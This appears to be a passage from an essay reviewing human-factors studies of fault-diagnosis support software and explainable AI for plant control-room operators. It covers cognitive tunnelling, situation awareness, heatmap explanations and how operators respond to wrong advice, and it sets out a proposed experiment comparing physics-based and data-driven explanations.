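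The operators' main worry was cognitive tunnelling, in which a person fixes on a small part of the information and misses the rest. In the leak scenario, they said the highlighted components might draw attention to the wrong information, and they would rather have been directed to the fall in letdown flow. The 2016 crews had noticed a similar effect with the on-screen procedures, as operators with a procedure in front of them at the control board felt inclined to concentrate on it and neglect other readings. The crews suggested letting the supervisor follow their progress from another desk and monitor the whole plant.

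Even an accurate highlight can misdirect operators' attention. At Toledo, a display that highlighted the overfilling fuel gas drum would have been correct, but it would have drawn attention to the drum instead of the open valve that was sending naphtha into it.

Ulrich and colleagues point out that operators can dismiss a diagnosis, and that the display marks the fault on a diagram of the system, where they can see related readings. These are sensible precautions, but the study did not test whether they would help the crew notice a wrong diagnosis. In the live scenarios, PRO-AID's diagnoses were sometimes vague but never identified a healthy part of the plant as faulty.

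### Operators with and without support

Controlled experiments with more people give clearer results, but only about support systems as a whole. Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, built a knowledge-based system that detected faults in a simulated nuclear plant and inferred their causes and consequences. They thought it might worsen operators' performance, because operators who only had to follow advice might lose concentration, while those who had to check the system as well as the plant might be overloaded.

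In the experiment, operators with the system diagnosed faults better than a control group when several failures occurred together, and when they had not practised the malfunction in training. Sassen and colleagues mention no other advantage in their summary. That is plausible, since an operator who has practised a fault may recognise it without help. But a fault that is new to the operators may still be one the software was built to diagnose, so the result doesn't show how people fare with a fault the system's builders left out, like the leak missing from the split pipe's signature table.

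More recent experiments use students instead of licensed operators. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) summarises one with 32 graduate students whose backgrounds resembled those of new nuclear operators. A system that helped them identify the right procedure for an abnormal event cut both their errors and their decision time by 25 percent.

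Abbas and colleagues ran an experiment on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 47 participants. Everyone had an alarm list and on-screen procedures. About half also had a suggestion box that could show the root cause of a developing failure before the alarm, the steps to take and the exact value for a controller. A probability model based on expert knowledge and the plant's physical equations produced the diagnosis, and a reinforcement-learning program calculated the controller value.

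The group with suggestions reacted and recovered faster, saw fewer alarms, reported less workload and followed the prescribed actions more closely. But the plant ended up in much the same state in both groups. When alarms flooded in, participants with the suggestion box found it hard to recover the plant and to follow the recommended values precisely. The Toledo operators most needed help in those conditions. The group without suggestions even scored better on overall performance, which is odd because Abbas and colleagues define that score by recovery time, and the group with suggestions recovered faster.

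The supported group also scored lower for situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing and what will happen next, although the paper's abstract reports an improvement. *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off in a support system that improved performance and reduced workload, but could lower awareness as operators came to depend on its guidance.

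Physiological data do not show whether the lower workload is a good sign. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) analysed 41 participants on the formaldehyde simulator, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. During critical alarms, the pupils of participants with decision support were on average 5 to 9 percent smaller than those of participants without it. Differences in pulse, skin temperature and sweating were not statistically significant. The researchers interpret the smaller pupils as a sign of lower mental effort, which could mean that the support removed unnecessary work or that participants had stopped thinking about the plant.

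In the study by Abbas and colleagues, participants who found the suggestions more explainable also had better situation awareness. But the researchers looked at many pairs of measures and kept correlations above 0.4. With about 25 people, two unrelated measures would pass that threshold about one time in 20. Better situation awareness could also have made the suggestions seem more explainable, since people who understand the plant well should find any suggestion easier to follow.

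### Displays that show physical relations

An experiment on display design comes closer to testing physical explanations. Ecological interface design starts from an analysis of how the plant works, rather than the conventional list of expected events, and turns the important relations into graphics. One such display shows the mass and energy entering and leaving equipment on the turbine side of a nuclear plant, with heat loss beside heat gain. An operator can see that a balance no longer holds without waiting for a software alert.

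Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, tested ecological displays with six licensed crews on a simulator of their own boiling-water reactor. They compared these displays with a computerised copy of the plant's old wall panels and an improved version that had small trend graphs. Each crew worked through six scenarios, three with disturbances that procedures covered and three in which the operators had to work out the problem themselves. An expert awarded points for actions on a list drawn up in advance, and the researchers adjusted the scores for workload.

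The ecological displays had a clear advantage only in the unanticipated scenarios, and only in the five to ten minutes before the first alarm. Lau and colleagues had expected these displays to help operators solve the problem after the alarm as well, but the differences there were negligible. Six crews are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The scores also came from an expert who watched the operators and could presumably see which display they were using.

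This agrees with the 1994 experiment, in which help mattered most for unfamiliar faults. It also suggests that physical relations are most useful early in a fault, when it is still small and its cause is unknown. But the ecological displays did not diagnose the faults, so the operators did the reasoning themselves. A plant that relies on a data-driven detector could give its staff the same benefit by showing a few mass and energy balances beside the detector's alarms. Engineers would have to write those balances, but not a complete diagnostic model.

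### The same advice with and without an explanation

Some of the best evidence on the effect of explanations comes from visual inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at a Siemens factory in Switzerland in which 48 workers each judged 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Software gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100, and a random half of the workers also saw a heatmap marking where the software suspected a defect. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for signs of disease in 50 chest X-rays, again with either a score alone or a score and a heatmap.

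The table gives average percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items caught and the share of good items passed.

| Measure | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lung lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Correct advice followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
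| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

The heatmaps improved overall accuracy in both experiments without slowing anyone down. With them, factory workers followed good advice more often and caught more of the software's mistakes. Radiologists also followed good advice more often, but they overruled fewer mistakes. Going by its published accuracy, the software was wrong on only five X-rays, so the drop amounts to about one extra mistake accepted for every three radiologists. Senoner and colleagues report no significance test for this drop.

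In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues found that explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice, which makes that drop harder to dismiss. The results of the two experiments may differ partly because the factory workers could compare the spot marked on the heatmap with an image of a faultless board shown beside each board they judged, while a shadow on an X-ray has no such reference.

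An operator with a pump's pressure readings is in a similar position to the factory worker. The crew that diagnosed the leaking seal could check the software's claim against instruments. Someone who sees only a ranked list of sensors or the name of a fault has less to check. If explanations are useful because operators can check them, physical diagnoses have an advantage, as long as the operator has the time and instruments to do so.

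The Siemens result also supports the case for data-driven detectors. A heatmap is a kind of feature attribution that marks where the software found something unusual without explaining how the defect arose, yet it considerably improved the workers' decisions. However, inspecting circuit boards is easier than diagnosing a plant in one respect, because a missing component is visible at the marked spot, whereas the sensor ranked highest in a contribution plot may be working properly and far from the fault.

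In Senoner and colleagues' study, people working with the software without heatmaps did worse than the software alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6 percent on the circuit boards and 82.2 percent on the X-rays. With heatmaps, both groups slightly outperformed the software. The result without heatmaps is similar to what Vaccaro and colleagues found in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), that human-AI teams often do worse than whichever partner is better alone.

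Plants can't leave every decision to the software or every decision to the operator, because which one is more reliable may change from fault to fault. The software will usually detect a slow leak sooner. An operator may know that a crew changed a gauge last month, as somebody at Toledo did, and that the software's model is therefore wrong. A good explanation would make clear which of them to believe, for instance by showing that the whole diagnosis depends on that gauge.

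### The missing comparison

None of these studies showed operators both a physics-based and a data-driven explanation of the same fault, and it appears that no published study has. Operators may decide better with a causal account, as advocates of physical models claim, but this is untested. Idaho's trials of VIPER, for example, collected opinions about a single display.

The split pipe could provide a fair test of the two kinds of explanation. Suppose branch A leaks 5 kg/s just before its meter. If the physical model's fault table omits the leak, the model identifies the total-flow meter as faulty. The principal component model also raises an alarm, and its contribution plot assigns 75 percent of the error to the total flow. The total-flow meter is actually accurate, so researchers could give two groups of operators the same wrong suspicion, supported by residuals for one group and a bar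 chart for the other, and count how many in each group replace the meter without inspecting the pipe.

The rest of the design addresses weaknesses in the existing studies. Every participant would use three displays in varying order: the name of the suspected fault alone, the name with ranked readings and their trends, and the name with the residuals that count for or against each candidate fault. The name and the time it appears would be the same on every display. A fixed template would make all the explanations equally fluent, so that differences in writing would not be mistaken for differences in the quality of the reasons. Some faults would be familiar from training and others new, and the software would be wrong often enough to measure how participants respond to its errors.

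That last requirement determines the size of the experiment. Suppose operators reject a wrong diagnosis 70 percent of the time with one display and 85 percent with another. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 120 wrong diagnoses per display. If each participant handles eight faults on each display and the software misdiagnoses two of them, the experiment needs about 60 people, ten times the number of operators in the 2016 trial. It needs more if some participants are consistently more sceptical than others. Chemical engineering students could do a first round, but experienced operators would have to repeat it, because checking a diagnosis depends on knowing the plant.

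Researchers should score what participants do, such as closing the right valve or replacing a good meter, as well as what they say the fault is. They should also pause the simulator occasionally to ask about parts of the plant the diagnosis didn't mention. Eye tracking would help detect attention tunnelling. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) combines eye movements with fault-detection performance. Some runs should include an alarm flood, since suggestions seemed to help least during floods.

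The best display might depend on how often the software is wrong. Suppose operators who see the ranked readings make good decisions 80 percent of the time when the diagnosis is right and 50 percent when it is wrong, while those who see the residuals do so 90 and 30 percent of the time. The residuals would then be the better choice as long as fewer than one diagnosis in three was wrong. If a bad decision after a wrong diagnosis did five times as much harm as one after a right diagnosis, they would be better only if fewer than one in eleven was wrong.
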